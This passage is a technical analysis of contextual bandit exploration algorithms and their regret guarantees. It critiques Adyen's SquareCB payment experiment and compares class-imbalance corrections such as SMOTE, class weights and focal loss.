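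The last fraction is the squared error on B times the probability of trying B. A serious mistake must therefore produce prediction error in the data, and the oracle's total prediction error is limited. The worse an action seems relative to the best one, the larger the model's error must be before it matters, so the policy can try that action less often.

In the example, suppose the action with a prediction of 0.89 actually succeeds 99% of the time. Then $u$ is 0.05 and $e$ is 0.10. At $\gamma$ = 1,000, the policy loses 0.05 on each payment it sends using the action with the highest prediction, just under the inequality's bound of 0.0503.

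If the predictions are right, exploration adds at most $(K-1)/\gamma$ regret per decision. The bound on total regret over $T$ decisions has one term that falls as $\gamma$ increases and another that rises, and the prescribed $\gamma$ roughly balances them.

The resulting limit can be very loose. For a linear model with 100 features, a good online method keeps the total squared error below $100\log(T/100)$. With four actions, 100 million decisions and 95% confidence, $\gamma$ is about 540 and the theorem's limit on the loss is 3.3 successes per 100 decisions, more than three times the gap between the two best actions in the example. A tighter proof can't always lower the limit, because Foster and Rakhlin construct problems in which any algorithm loses an amount of order $\sqrt{T}$, even though the rewards contain no noise and the best action is always 25 percentage points ahead.

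Researchers tune $\gamma$ by experiment. *Practical Contextual Bandits with Feedback Graphs* (2023) sets it to $c\sqrt{Kt}$ at decision $t$ and tries values of $c$ from 8 to 128. With ten actions, $\gamma$ is between about 2,500 and 40,000 at decision 10,000. *Pearl* (2023), a software library for production use, combines SquareCB with neural networks. On four public datasets, it matched a policy built from diverse data collected in advance. When Foster and Rakhlin published SquareCB, they knew of no large-scale deployment of any general-purpose algorithm with provably optimal regret.

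### What the guarantee assumes

The main assumption, *realizability*, is that the class of models contains the true expected-reward function $f^*$ and that this function stays the same throughout. The mix of cases can change in any way, even if an adversary picks them. But the assumption fails if a bank changes its approval rules and the features don't reveal the change.

Real models are usually at least slightly wrong. If the best model in the class can be off by up to $\xi$ for any case and action, the upper bound on regret grows by an amount of order $\xi\sqrt{K}\,T$. More data does not shrink this increase per decision. With four actions and an error of one percentage point, it is two lost successes per 100 decisions, before a constant factor.

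The theorem also gives a different $\gamma$ for a misspecified model. With these numbers, $\gamma$ never exceeds about 283, however long the policy runs, which means exploring 23% of the time on the example payment. To protect against the worst case, the policy must keep exploring a lot even if the model's permanent error is small.

The oracle must also minimize squared error or another strongly convex loss, such as log loss, the standard choice for predicting success or failure. Both losses push predictions toward the true success rates, which matters because the formula uses the sizes of the gaps, not just the order of the actions. Halving every gap in the example would leave the order unchanged but raise exploration at $\gamma$ = 1,000 from 10% to 16%.

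Finally, SquareCB needs an *online oracle*, which makes a prediction, receives the outcome and updates after every decision. *Instance-Dependent Complexity of Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this process in Vowpal Wabbit, a machine-learning package that updates its model one record at a time. The theorem assumes that the oracle's total error stays low on any sequence of actions, even when the feedback loop makes those actions depend on the oracle's earlier predictions.

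### Retraining in batches

Most deployed systems use an *offline oracle*, a routine that fits a model to a fixed batch of data. In *Bypassing the Monster*, Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020) proved that the same formula works with an offline oracle. Their algorithm, FALCON, divides time into epochs, which correspond to generations. At the start of each epoch, it fits a model to all the data so far by least squares and sets a higher $\gamma$, then keeps both fixed until the next epoch.

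If each epoch doubles the total amount of data, FALCON needs about 27 fits for 100 million decisions. A company that knows the number of decisions in advance can use a faster schedule with only five fits. SquareCB would update its model 100 million times. FALCON also handles delayed rewards easily, since it uses them only when an epoch ends.

In return, FALCON needs the stronger assumption that cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution. *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) likewise describes FALCON as differing from SquareCB in both its oracle and its assumption about the cases.

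A second version, FALCON+, accepts any offline regression method but trains only on the previous epoch. Simchi-Levi and Xu discard the older data because their assumption about the oracle requires independent records collected by a single policy, and a log from several generations mixes records from different policies. Discarding the older data loses little when epochs double in length, because the latest epoch holds half of all the data.

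Let $\mathcal{E}(n)$ be a limit on the model's mean squared error after training on $n$ records, and let $n_m$ be the length of epoch $m$. The regret of FALCON+ is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{K}\sum_{m\ge 2} n_m\sqrt{\mathcal{E}(n_{m-1})}$$

This is useful only if the epochs keep growing. If they all have the same length $n$, the limit per decision stays at $\sqrt{K\,\mathcal{E}(n)}$ no matter how often the company retrains. With four actions, one million decisions per epoch and $\mathcal{E}(n) = 100/n$, that limit is two lost successes per 100 decisions, ignoring constants.

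Raising $\gamma$ is also riskier with a fixed training window. In FALCON, quadrupling the data only doubles $\gamma$, so the policy still tries each poor-looking action more times in total. But if the window always holds one million payments like the one in the example, raising $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts the records of the worst action from about 9,600 to 1,000. Adyen's fixed 30-day window mixes data from several generations, so neither version's guarantee applies directly.

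A misspecified model hurts FALCON+ much as it hurts SquareCB. The extra loss again grows in proportion to the number of decisions, and the company has to know an upper bound on the model's error to set $\gamma$.

### Guarantees for each kind of case

Qin and Zhang (2026), in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, extended FALCON into a more general framework called OE2D, which can also handle very large sets of actions. For each case, it looks for probabilities that give both a high predicted reward and good *coverage*, meaning enough data on each action to evaluate it. With a short list of separate actions, it chooses the probabilities that maximize

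$$\sum_a p(a)\,\hat f(x,a) + \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_a \log p(a)$$

The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so the policy never drops an action completely. The solution is $p(a) = 1/(\nu+\gamma\Delta_a)$, where $\Delta_a$ is the predicted gap and $\nu$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula is close to SquareCB's, but on the example payment at $\gamma$ = 1,000 it explores 11.9% of the time instead of 10.0%.

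Earlier analyses of offline oracles bounded the regret averaged over all cases. Qin and Zhang bound the regret for each kind of case separately, and suggest that this could help guarantee the quality of treatment for every patient. However, the bound for one kind of case depends on how accurate past models were on that kind. Ordinary training controls only the average error, so the guarantee for a rare kind of patient may be weak.

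They also allow the mix of cases to change. Suppose that each kind of case is always between $1/A$ and $A$ times as common as in some reference mix. With $D$ actions and a finite class $\mathcal{F}$ of models, regret is then at most of order

$$\sqrt{A^3\,T D\log(|\mathcal{F}|/\delta)}$$

up to logarithmic factors. Compared with a fixed mix, the limit is 2.8 times as high for $A = 2$ and 8 times as high for $A = 4$. To Qin and Zhang's knowledge, this is the first result of its kind for offline oracles. It could cover a moderate fall in the number of non-native speakers who use a voice assistant. But if such a group disappears entirely, no value of $A$ is large enough. The reward function must also stay the same, so the result does not cover a bank that starts responding differently to an action.

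| Algorithm | Oracle | Data for each fit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RegCB | Offline, weighted least squares | All past data | Fixed mix |
| SquareCB | Online | One new record per update | Any sequence |
| FALCON | Offline, least squares | All past data | Fixed mix |
| FALCON+ | Offline, any regression method | Previous epoch | Fixed mix |
| OE2D | Offline, any regression method | Previous epoch | Fixed mix, or shifts within a factor $A$ |

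### Why a generation can still be worse than the last

These theorems all bound cumulative regret, not the change in performance from one generation to the next. In the earlier example of a linear model with 100 features and four actions, a policy that lost one success per 100 decisions in odd weeks and two in even weeks would lose an average of 1.5 per 100 decisions, well within the limit of 3.3 for a run of 100 million decisions. The limit would rule out this pattern only for runs of more than about 500 million decisions.

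In Qin and Zhang's analysis, the bound for each epoch includes the largest error term from all the epochs up to that point. A bad generation can therefore weaken the guarantee for later ones, although this effect fades as $\gamma$ rises.

If the assumptions hold and the training data keeps growing, the average loss must approach zero, so large swings can't continue forever. With a fixed training window or a misspecified model, the bound on the average loss stops shrinking, and the theorems no longer rule out permanent oscillation.

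## The Adyen payments experiment

Adyen's system has both a fixed training window and an imperfect reward model. Vangara and Egg tested SquareCB against epsilon-greedy on part of Adyen's live traffic, then trained new models on the data each policy collected. SquareCB got slightly more payments authorized, but the model trained on its data did worse than the model trained on data from epsilon-greedy.

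They posted a first account in November 2024 and revised it for a peer-reviewed workshop in August 2025 (*The 5th International Workshop on Online and Adaptive Recommender Systems*, OARS, 2025). The main numbers are the same in both versions, but the explanation changed.

### How the test worked

The reward model consisted of 1,000 boosted decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. It learned from 180 million payments over 30 days, about 90% of them successful. Each record held 56 features, the action taken and whether the bank authorized the payment. One feature was the authorization rate over the previous seven days, which depends partly on earlier policies' actions. Training took about four hours on 32 processor cores.

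Before the policy chose, Adyen removed actions that contracts or card-network rules forbade, then any that looked risky because of past fraud or poor authorization rates in live monitoring. The two filters together typically left four actions. The risk filter kept some failures out of the log whichever policy was running.

Each policy in the test received 5% of live traffic. The baselines were epsilon-greedy policies with nominal exploration rates of 1%, 4% and 6%, and SquareCB ran with values of $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 50,000. Vangara and Egg write that the test lasted four weeks, but their table of test arms lists only one week for two of its three SquareCB arms.

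They chose $\gamma$ partly by checking that SquareCB's actions had nearly the same predicted success as those of a policy that never explores. This check limits the immediate loss in success from exploring, but doesn't measure how useful the data will be to the next model.

### Departures from SquareCB's assumptions

SquareCB's theorem assumes an oracle that updates after every decision, but Adyen's updates once a week because boosted trees are hard to update one payment at a time. A suitable online oracle for such models may not exist, since in 2020 Simchi-Levi and Xu knew of efficient ones only for specific classes of function. FALCON's guarantee for batch training doesn't apply directly either, because Adyen discards data older than 30 days. In the 2024 version, Vangara and Egg list this "short-term memory" as a separate departure from the theory.

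Two other departures are probably milder. Adyen trains with log loss instead of squared error, which Foster and Rakhlin allow if realizability holds. The number of available actions also varies from payment to payment, while the theorem fixes it at $K$. Adyen's version of the formula uses the current payment's number. This should do little harm because the proof treats each decision separately, although the guarantee would presumably have to use the largest number, 15.

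The most serious departure is from realizability. Vangara and Egg accept that their model partly violates it, and there is evidence that reward models at Adyen can be badly wrong. *Off-policy Evaluation for Payments at Adyen* (Egg, 2025) compared several ways of predicting A/B test results from old logs. One used a boosted reward model to predict how well each new policy would do. Its predictions correlated negatively with the actual results, whereas two methods that reweighted the logged outcomes, without a reward model, had correlations above 0.8. Egg suggests the reward model may be misspecified. Adyen's existing policies were epsilon-greedy at the time, so data from SquareCB is unlikely to have caused the reward model's errors.

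### SquareCB's small gain

The best SquareCB variant authorized 0.1% more payments than the epsilon-greedy baseline. Vangara and Egg estimate that this would add 9 million authorized payments a year. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. With 5% of the traffic in the 180-million-payment dataset, each arm would receive about 8.4 million payments in four weeks. At a 90% success rate, the standard error of the difference between two arms would be about 0.015 percentage points, roughly a sixth of the effect. The real arms may have been larger, since a 0.1% gain adds 9 million payments a year only if Adyen handles about 10 billion.

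Vangara and Egg expected SquareCB to explore less than epsilon-greedy, but some variants explored much more:

| Policy | Setting | Effective exploration rate |
|---|---|---|
| SquareCB | $\gamma$ = 1,000 | 13.0% |
| SquareCB | $\gamma$ = 4,000 | 6.5% |
| SquareCB | $\gamma$ = 7,000 | 4.6% |
| SquareCB | $\gamma$ = 10,000 | 3.6% |
| SquareCB | $\gamma$ = 50,000 | 1.2% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $\varepsilon$ = 6% | 3.41% |
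| Epsilon-greedy | $\varepsilon$ = 4% | 2.3% |
| Epsilon-greedy | $\varepsilon$ = 1% | 0.7% |

The fairest comparison is between SquareCB at $\gamma$ = 10,000 and epsilon-greedy at 6%, because they explored almost equally often. SquareCB performed better, so its exploration must have reduced performance less.

In the table, raising $\gamma$ from 1,000 to 10,000 cut SquareCB's exploration by a factor of 3.6. The same change cuts it by a factor of more than 7 on the example payment in the previous section, which has gaps of 1, 5 and 10 percentage points. Adyen's policy must therefore have done much of its exploring on payments where the predictions were nearly tied. Boosted trees can produce exact ties, because they predict the same value for every action if none of the splits a payment passes through involves the action. Exploring on tied or nearly tied payments reduces performance only slightly,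 but it also does little to show which actions are bad.

Vangara and Egg then split the traffic in two. SquareCB did 11% better than epsilon-greedy on exploration traffic, where the policy took an action other than the one it predicted to be best, and 0.33% worse on the remaining exploitation traffic. The two effects nearly cancel out, although they write that the gain far outweighs the loss. With exploration at 3.6% of traffic and similar success rates in both parts, the gain adds about 0.40% and the loss subtracts 0.32%, for a net gain of 0.08%, close to the measured 0.1%. If less than 2.9% of traffic were exploration, the net effect would be negative.

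These two figures are also less reliable than the overall one. Random assignment gives each arm a similar mix of payments, but each policy determines which payments it explores. Suppose an easy payment has predicted success rates of 97%, 97% and 96%, and a difficult one has 80%, 70% and 60%. SquareCB explores the easy payment far more often, while epsilon-greedy explores both equally. SquareCB's exploration group therefore gets more of the easy payments, which raises the success rate there and lowers it in the exploitation group, even if no payment's outcome changes.

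Vangara and Egg give two explanations for the loss on exploitation traffic. The reward model is imperfect, and SquareCB explores more when predictions are close together. Close predictions are common on payments with more than two available actions, which they expect to succeed less often. But if those payments are less likely to succeed, moving them out of the exploitation group should have raised that group's success rate.

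SquareCB also spread its choices slightly more evenly over the actions. Vangara and Egg measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if a policy uses every action equally often and approaches 1 if it uses only one of many. The coefficient was 0.397 under epsilon-greedy and 0.393 under SquareCB. The difference came from payments with many possible actions, since the two policies behaved almost identically on payments with only two. Vangara and Egg don't say which SquareCB variant they measured, so the small improvement may simply reflect more exploration.

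### The next model did worse

For the second generation, Vangara and Egg trained one model on data from epsilon-greedy and another on data from SquareCB. They deployed both as epsilon-greedy policies so that differences in exploration would not obscure the effect of the training data. The policy trained on SquareCB's data did 0.2% worse, a loss twice the size of SquareCB's original gain. Successes made up 87.4% of the rewards in the epsilon-greedy data and 93.5% in the SquareCB data.

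This comparison was between two second-generation models, so it doesn't show that either did worse than the first generation. The model trained on SquareCB's data could have improved on its predecessor and still finished 0.2% behind the other. Vangara and Egg also did not report a test of SquareCB running on a model trained on SquareCB's data, which is the setup Adyen would have had if it had adopted the algorithm permanently.

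The paper does not give the sizes of the two training sets or the length of the second test. If the epsilon-greedy data came from more traffic, that alone could have produced the better model. The paper also reports only one model of each kind. Adyen's boosting setup fits each tree to a random 80% of the records and 80% of the features, so two models trained on the same data would differ somewhat. The difference may be small with so many records, but measuring it would require repeated training.

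### A six-point rise that doesn't add up

The two success shares, 87.4% and 93.5%, are hard to reconcile with the 0.1% gain in the first test, which would raise 87.4% only to about 87.5%. Epsilon-greedy explored on at most 3.41% of payments, so even if SquareCB had turned every failed exploration into a success, the overall rate would have risen by at most about 3.4 percentage points.

Perhaps the shares describe only the exploration traffic. A rise from 87.4% to 93.5% is a relative gain of 7%, which is closer to the 11% reported for that group. This reading would also mean that SquareCB's exploratory actions succeeded more often than the 90% average for all payments, which would happen if it mostly explored easy payments. But exploration was only about 3.5% of traffic, so a six-point rise there would lift the overall success share by about 0.2 points, say from 90.0% to 90.2%. Such a small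 change in the balance of the training data seems unlikely to do much damage.

If the shares describe the full training sets instead, the sets must have differed in more than the exploration method. They may have covered different merchants or dates, or Adyen may have filtered them differently. Any such difference could also explain why one model was worse.

Vangara and Egg mainly blame class imbalance. They argue that a reward model must be trained on failures to distinguish good actions from bad ones, and that SquareCB produces fewer failures. In the 2025 version they add a second cause, the loss of uniform coverage. Unlike epsilon-greedy, SquareCB concentrates its exploration on the actions and payments where the predictions are close.

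The difference in coverage can be large. In a million payments like the earlier example, the worst of four actions succeeds 84% of the time, 10 points less than the best. Epsilon-greedy at 6% tries that action 15,000 times and records 2,400 failures. SquareCB at $\gamma$ = 10,000 tries it about 1,000 times and records 160 failures. Failures make up 16% of the action's records either way, but the next model has less evidence about the action after SquareCB because it has fewer records of both successes and failures.

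The experiment changed balance and coverage together, so it can't show which one mattered. Adyen could have separated their effects by training a third model on the epsilon-greedy data, with failures deleted at random until 93.5% of the records were successes. If that model had done as badly as the one trained on SquareCB's data, imbalance would be the more likely cause.

### The Goldfish Effect

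In the 2024 version, Vangara and Egg went further and proposed that good and bad generations might alternate. They called this the "Goldfish Effect", because the system soon forgets its past failures. Their argument has six steps:

1. A strong policy makes fewer mistakes, so it records fewer failures.
2. The short training window discards the older failures.
3. A model trained on the remaining data is worse at predicting failure.
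4. The policy built on that model does worse.
5. The weaker model leads to more exploration, which brings failures back into the data.
6. The next model trained on those data is better, and the cycle starts again.

The experiment gives some support to steps 1 and 4. It did not test step 2, which would require comparing a short window with a longer one. Step 3 is an inference from the policy's results, since Vangara and Egg do not report how well either second-generation model predicted failures. They did not measure steps 5 and 6.

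Step 5 is the least certain. SquareCB explores more if a weaker model's predictions are closer together, but a weak model can also be overconfident and make predictions that are further apart, which would reduce exploration. And the second-generation policies in the test were epsilon-greedy, so their exploration rate didn't depend on the model.

A weaker policy also produces failures by choosing badly when it isn't exploring, but there may be too few of these to matter. A policy that does 0.2% worse adds about two failures per 1,000 payments, while Vangara and Egg report a fall from 12.6% failures to 6.5%, or 61 per 1,000. The extra failures would have to be unusually informative to restore the next model's performance.

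The test was also too short to show a full cycle, which would probably take at least two months. SquareCB's data would fill the 30-day window only at the fifth retraining, and the weaker policy's data would then take about another month to replace it. Most training sets during the cycle would mix data from stronger and weaker policies, which should make the swings in performance smaller.

Adyen's 2020 system had already run for about that long with non-uniform exploration. Van Rooijen picked exploratory actions with a softmax formula, which gives higher probabilities to actions with higher predicted success. The model retrained weekly over about two months. At a telecom company, it took some time to improve but then beat the older A/B-testing method. This is weak evidence against a quick decline. Another important difference is that the system weighted each training record by the inverse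 of the probability of the chosen action, so rarely used actions counted for more.

Vangara and Egg don't describe any such weights in the later system, and Egg reports that the logs of Adyen's existing epsilon-greedy models lacked action probabilities. Vangara and Egg plan to use counterfactual risk minimization next, which would bring back weighting in a more developed form.

The 2024 version ends with a broader claim, that supervised learning and bandit optimization are inherently incompatible because failures become scarcer as regret approaches zero. But even a policy with zero regret would keep recording failures, because a bank will decline a card with no money on it however Adyen submits the payment. The policy would stop collecting evidence about the actions it no longer takes, which is again a problem of coverage.

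Vangara and Egg called the oscillation only "potential" in 2024, and in the 2025 version they dropped the term, along with the Goldfish section, the discussion of short-term memory and the claim of incompatibility. In 2024 they wrote that the imbalance "resulted in" the 0.2% loss, and in 2025 that it "correlates with" the loss, although a figure caption still attributes the loss to imbalance. The new abstract still refers to "fluctuations in performance across iterations", which a single comparison between two second-generation models can't establish.

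### A full cycle in simulation

A closely related algorithm, FALCON+, does go through the whole cycle in a simulation in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021). It trains each generation only on data from the previous epoch. Each case had a single feature $x$, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Action 1 had an expected reward of 1 if $x$ was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, while action 2 always had an expected reward of 0.5. The best policy takes action 1 when $x$ is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise, for an average reward of 0.75.

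The reward model was linear, so it could not represent the sudden jump in action 1's reward. Suppose it fits a separate line for each action, and ignore noise and exploration. The cycle is then easy to work out by hand:

- If the log contains action 1 at all values of $x$, the best line for its reward is $-0.25 + 1.5x$. This crosses 0.5 exactly at $x = 0.5$, so the next policy is perfect.
- The perfect policy takes action 1 only when $x$ is above 0.5, where the reward is always 1. The new line is flat at 1, so action 1 looks best everywhere.
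- The next policy always takes action 1, and its average reward falls to 0.5. But its log again contains action 1 at all values of $x$, so the generation after it is perfect.

In the full simulation, with noise and exploration, Krishnamurthy and colleagues found that individual runs switched between epochs of very low and very high regret. Average regret over 50 runs fell at first, then rose, even though each epoch was about twice as long as the one before. FALCON+ explores less over time, and eventually it explored too little to correct the linear model's errors.

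This cycle resembles the Goldfish Effect, since failures of action 1 are absent from the good policy's log and reappear in the bad policy's. But they disappear because the good policy stops using action 1 where it fails, and the linear model then extrapolates from the cases where it succeeds. A more flexible model could treat low values of $x$ separately and would need only a few exploratory records there to correct its predictions. Adyen's boosted trees are that flexible, and with a fixed $\gamma$ its exploration wouldn't steadily fade as it does in FALCON+. The same problem could still affect rare kinds of payment if exploration supplies too few records of an action for the trees to learn where it fails.

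## What a shortage of failures does to a reward model

As a policy improves, successes make up a larger share of its log, the mix of cases and actions shifts toward the actions the policy favours, and each weak action has fewer examples, both failures and successes. Vangara and Egg mainly blame the rising share of successes, or class imbalance, for the weaker second-generation model at Adyen. But a log can have plenty of data on every action, or almost none on one of them, whatever its class balance.

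### Why choosing actions doesn't bias the model by itself

Suppose a policy picks each action using only the recorded features and a random number. For a given kind of payment $x$ and action $a$, the choice then has no connection with whether the payment would succeed:

$$P(r \mid x, a, \text{policy chose } a) = P(r \mid x, a)$$

If an action succeeds 70% of the time on some kind of payment, it will succeed in about 70% of the logged attempts, whether there are a hundred or a million. A better policy raises the overall success rate by making fewer such attempts, but the action's own success rate stays at 70%. Selecting records by their outcome would change the logged rate. For example, if a faulty database lost half of all failures, the action's logged success rate would rise to 82%.

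Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, prove a stronger result. In *covariate shift*, the training data and the cases that matter have different mixes of inputs, but the same relationship between input and outcome. If the model class contains that relationship, ordinary maximum likelihood needs no correction for the shift. With enough data, no other method can beat it by more than a constant factor. (Minimizing log loss, as Adyen does, is maximum likelihood.) The expected extra loss is of order

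$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})}{n}$$

where $\mathcal{I}_S$ measures how much a training record reveals about each parameter, $\mathcal{I}_T$ how much each parameter matters for the target cases, and $n$ is the number of training records. For a model with a separate success rate for each combination $c$ of case and action, the top of the fraction is

$$\sum_c \frac{q_T(c)}{q_S(c)}$$

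where $q_S$ is the combination's share of the training data and $q_T$ its share of the target mix. With two equally important actions, the sum is 2 if the log splits evenly between them, 5.6 if it splits 90:10 and 25.5 if it splits 98:2. The last log needs nearly 13 times as many records as the first for the same accuracy. The success rates cancel out of the sum, so in this model only coverage matters.

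Like the guarantee for FALCON+, the theorem assumes independent records from one fixed distribution, so it doesn't apply exactly to Adyen's 30-day window.

### Where the argument breaks down

A misspecified model can be wrong even with unlimited data, as the linear model is in the cycle at the end of the previous section. Ge and colleagues prove that in some misspecified problems plain maximum likelihood converges to the wrong answer, while a version that reweights records to match the target mix converges to the right one. They also cite work showing that unweighted fitting can be suboptimal for some more flexible methods, so their optimality result may not carry over to boosted trees.

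Unrecorded factors that affect both the choice of action and the reward cause a different kind of error. Suppose half of a company's payments come from trusted customers. Whichever action the company takes, these payments succeed 95% of the time and the rest succeed 75% of the time. A business rule assigns action A to 80% of the trusted payments and action B to 80% of the others, and the log doesn't record who is trusted. Action A then appears to succeed 91% of the time and action B 79%, and more data only makes this false 12-point difference look more certain.

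Something similar could happen at Adyen, where a risk filter removes actions whose authorization rates look poor in live monitoring. If the model's features don't capture what the filter reacted to, an action's logged results will come mostly from periods when the action was working well.

Combinations of bank and action that are missing from the log are an even harder problem. If the policy never tried an action at some bank, the model has to extrapolate from other banks or actions, much as a lender has to guess about applicants it rejected. Even a correctly specified model can't always fill this gap, because several sets of parameters may fit the log equally well but give different predictions for the missing combination.

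### A thousand exploratory payments

Small samples are the most common problem and the easiest to mistake for imbalance. Suppose a company makes 1,000 exploratory payments using two actions, a strong one that succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one that succeeds 70% of the time. If the company splits them evenly, it gets 50 failures from the strong action and 150 from the weak one, for a total of 200. If a better policy uses the strong action 900 times and the weak one 100 times, the company gets 90 and 30 failures, for a total of 120.

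The standard error of an action's measured success rate is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the true rate and $n$ the number of attempts. For the weak action it rises from 0.020 to 0.046. Two further splits help separate balance from coverage:

| Strong / weak attempts | Failures | Success share | Standard error, weak action | Standard error, difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 / 500 | 200 | 80% | 0.020 | 0.024 |
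| 900 / 100 | 120 | 88% | 0.046 | 0.047 |
| 4,500 / 500 | 600 | 88% | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 100 / 900 | 280 | 72% | 0.015 | 0.034 |

The 900/100 and 4,500/500 logs have the same imbalance between successes and failures, but the larger one measures the weak action as accurately as the even split does. The 100/900 log has the best balance, yet it compares the two actions less accurately than the even split because it has too few attempts with the strong one. The damage comes from having too few records of one action. It occurs alongside a shortage of failures because the action that loses records is also the one that fails most.

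A standard error of 0.047 is small compared with a 20-point difference. But suppose the payments are spread evenly over 20 banks and the model estimates each bank separately. With the even split, the weak action looks better than the strong one at about 2% of banks. With the 900/100 split, the weak action has only five attempts at each bank, and it looks better at about 17% of them, usually because all five attempts succeeded. A greedy policy would then use the weak action at those banks and record its failures, and the next retraining would probably correct the mistake.

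### How much the number of failures matters

Failures carry more information than successes when they are rare. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves that the variance of the estimated parameters then shrinks as the number of rare events grows, not as the total number of records grows. A log of ten million payments with 1,000 failures is therefore much less informative than you would expect from its size.

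For a single action with $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the variance of its estimated log-odds is roughly

$$\frac{1}{s} + \frac{1}{f}$$

In the even split above, the weak action has 350 successes and 150 failures, and the failures account for 70% of this variance. This partly supports Vangara and Egg's view that failures are essential for training, but the failures have to come from the action being measured. In the 900/100 log, three-quarters of the failures come from the strong action, which the company has already measured well.

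The formula also implies that extra successes are harmless. With ten successes for every failure, the variance is only 10% higher than it would be with unlimited successes. Wang proves that discarding most of the common class loses little or no accuracy, as long as what remains still far outnumbers the rare class. Duplicating the rare class can make the estimates less accurate.

An overall shortage of failures seems unlikely at Adyen's scale. Even if the 93.5% success share describes a whole training set of 8.4 million payments, that set would hold about 546,000 failures. Wang's result suggests that standard errors would be about 39% larger at that share than at the 87.4% share from epsilon-greedy, an increase that matters only where the errors were already large.

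XGBoost, the boosting software that Adyen uses, adds a small effect of its own. By default, it rejects a split unless the values of $p(1-p)$ in each resulting group add up to at least 1, where $p$ is the current predicted success rate. Each group therefore needs about 11 payments at a prediction of 90%, 21 at 95% and 101 at 99%. When payments almost always succeed, the trees need more records to separate out an action that fails. Adyen's published settings don't include this threshold, so the company may have kept the default.

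### Does rebalancing help?

Engineers often respond to imbalance by *resampling*, which means duplicating rare-class records, discarding common-class ones or creating artificial rare ones. SMOTE, the best-known method for creating artificial records, places each one at a random point between a real rare-class record and one of its nearest neighbours in the same class. *Class weights* leave the data unchanged but count errors on the rare class more heavily.

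*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) found that 68 of 69 papers proposing such methods rated their own method the best overall. Independent tests are less favorable, at least for strong models. In the 2026 paper's own benchmark, SMOTE did not improve how well random forests or boosted trees ranked cases, as measured by AUC. Weaker models can gain a lot. In an older benchmark the paper cites, on 104 datasets, SMOTE raised the average AUC of a single decision tree from 0.812 to 0.881.

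Results on medical data are similar. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models, including boosted trees and a neural network, on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients. Duplicating rare cases lowered AUC by 0.002, discarding common ones lowered it by 0.004, and SMOTE lowered it by 0.01. All three methods made the predicted probabilities worse.

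The results still depend on the model and the data. In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) simulated patients, only 2% of whom had the event to be predicted. Every correction they tried made XGBoost worse at ranking patients, but made random forests and support vector machines better at it. In *Tabular Imbalanced Learning*, Liu and Luo (2026) compared more than 40 methods on 57 datasets and found that none was consistently best.

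For neural networks, Intharah and colleagues describe a method from image recognition that learns the network's internal features from the original, imbalanced data, then rebalances the data only to retrain the final classifier. These features are at least as good as those learned from rebalanced data, so imbalance apparently does little harm to feature learning.

These studies mostly compare ways of treating the same imbalanced data, so they show that rebalancing adds little to a strong model, but they don't show that losing failures is harmless. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations, most models ranked patients less well when events fell from 20% to 2% of cases, even though the researchers had calculated an adequate sample size for each setting.

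Rebalancing helps a bandit even less. It usually helps a classifier by making it flag more of the rare cases, but van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) found in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* that moving the classifier's cutoff did this just as well. A bandit policy has no cutoff to move, because it compares the predictions for different actions on the same payment.

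Rebalancing also can't fill gaps in coverage. If an action has no records at a bank, duplicating or weighting existing records won't add any. SMOTE might place an artificial failure there, but that would be a guess about the bank.

### How class weights change exploration

Weighting each failure $w$ times as heavily as a success multiplies the fitted odds of failure by $w$. A well-specified model that should predict a success rate of $p$ then predicts

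$$p' = \frac{p}{p + w(1-p)}$$

With 90% successes, balancing the classes means $w = 9$. The table applies this to the payment with four actions used earlier to illustrate SquareCB, at $\gamma$ = 1,000:

| True success rate | Prediction with class weights | Probability of choosing the action, no weights | Probability with class weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 63.5% | 90.0% | 96.7% |
| 93% | 59.6% | 7.1% | 2.3% |
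| 89% | 47.3% | 1.9% | 0.6% |
| 84% | 36.8% | 0.96% | 0.4% |

Exploration falls from 10.0% to 3.3% although the company has learned nothing new about the actions. On a difficult payment, where two actions succeed 20% and 10% of the time, the same weights shrink the gap between their predicted success rates from 10 points to 1.5 and raise exploration from 1.0% to 5.9%. Class weights meant to correct the training data can therefore further reduce coverage on easy payments, which are the most common at Adyen.

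The weights would have little effect on an epsilon-greedy policy because they don't change the order of the actions. So they would probably have done little for the second-generation policies in Adyen's test, which were all epsilon-greedy.

*Focal loss*, which comes from deep learning, reduces the weight of examples the model already predicts well. It multiplies the log loss by $(1-p_t)^g$, where $p_t$ is the predicted probability of the outcome that occurred. With the common setting $g = 2$, the prediction that minimizes this loss for an action that succeeds 94% of the time is about 74%. For success rates of 99% and 98%, the predictions are about 85% and 81%, so the gap nearly quadruples. Focal loss is also awkward to use with boosted trees. As Liu and Luo explain, boosted trees need a loss with manageable first and second derivatives, although recent software supports more such losses.

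Real models may shift less than these formulas suggest. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, tested how well the probabilities predicted by random forests and boosted trees matched actual rates on five datasets. Liu used expected calibration error, the average gap between prediction and outcome after sorting predictions into ten bins. The error was 0.052 without any correction, 0.058 with class weights, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 after discarding common-class records. Class weights had a small effect, probably because large tree ensembles can fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves the weights little to change.

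The worst case was a dataset with 70 common records for every rare one, where discarding common records raised the error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to having only about 50 training records left, because a model trained on a balanced random subsample of the same size did equally badly. But that subsample is nearly identical to the set left after discarding, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and balance. Balance alone could explain the error, because a model that learned nothing from balanced data would predict 50% for everyone when the true rate was 1.4%.

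### Recalibration

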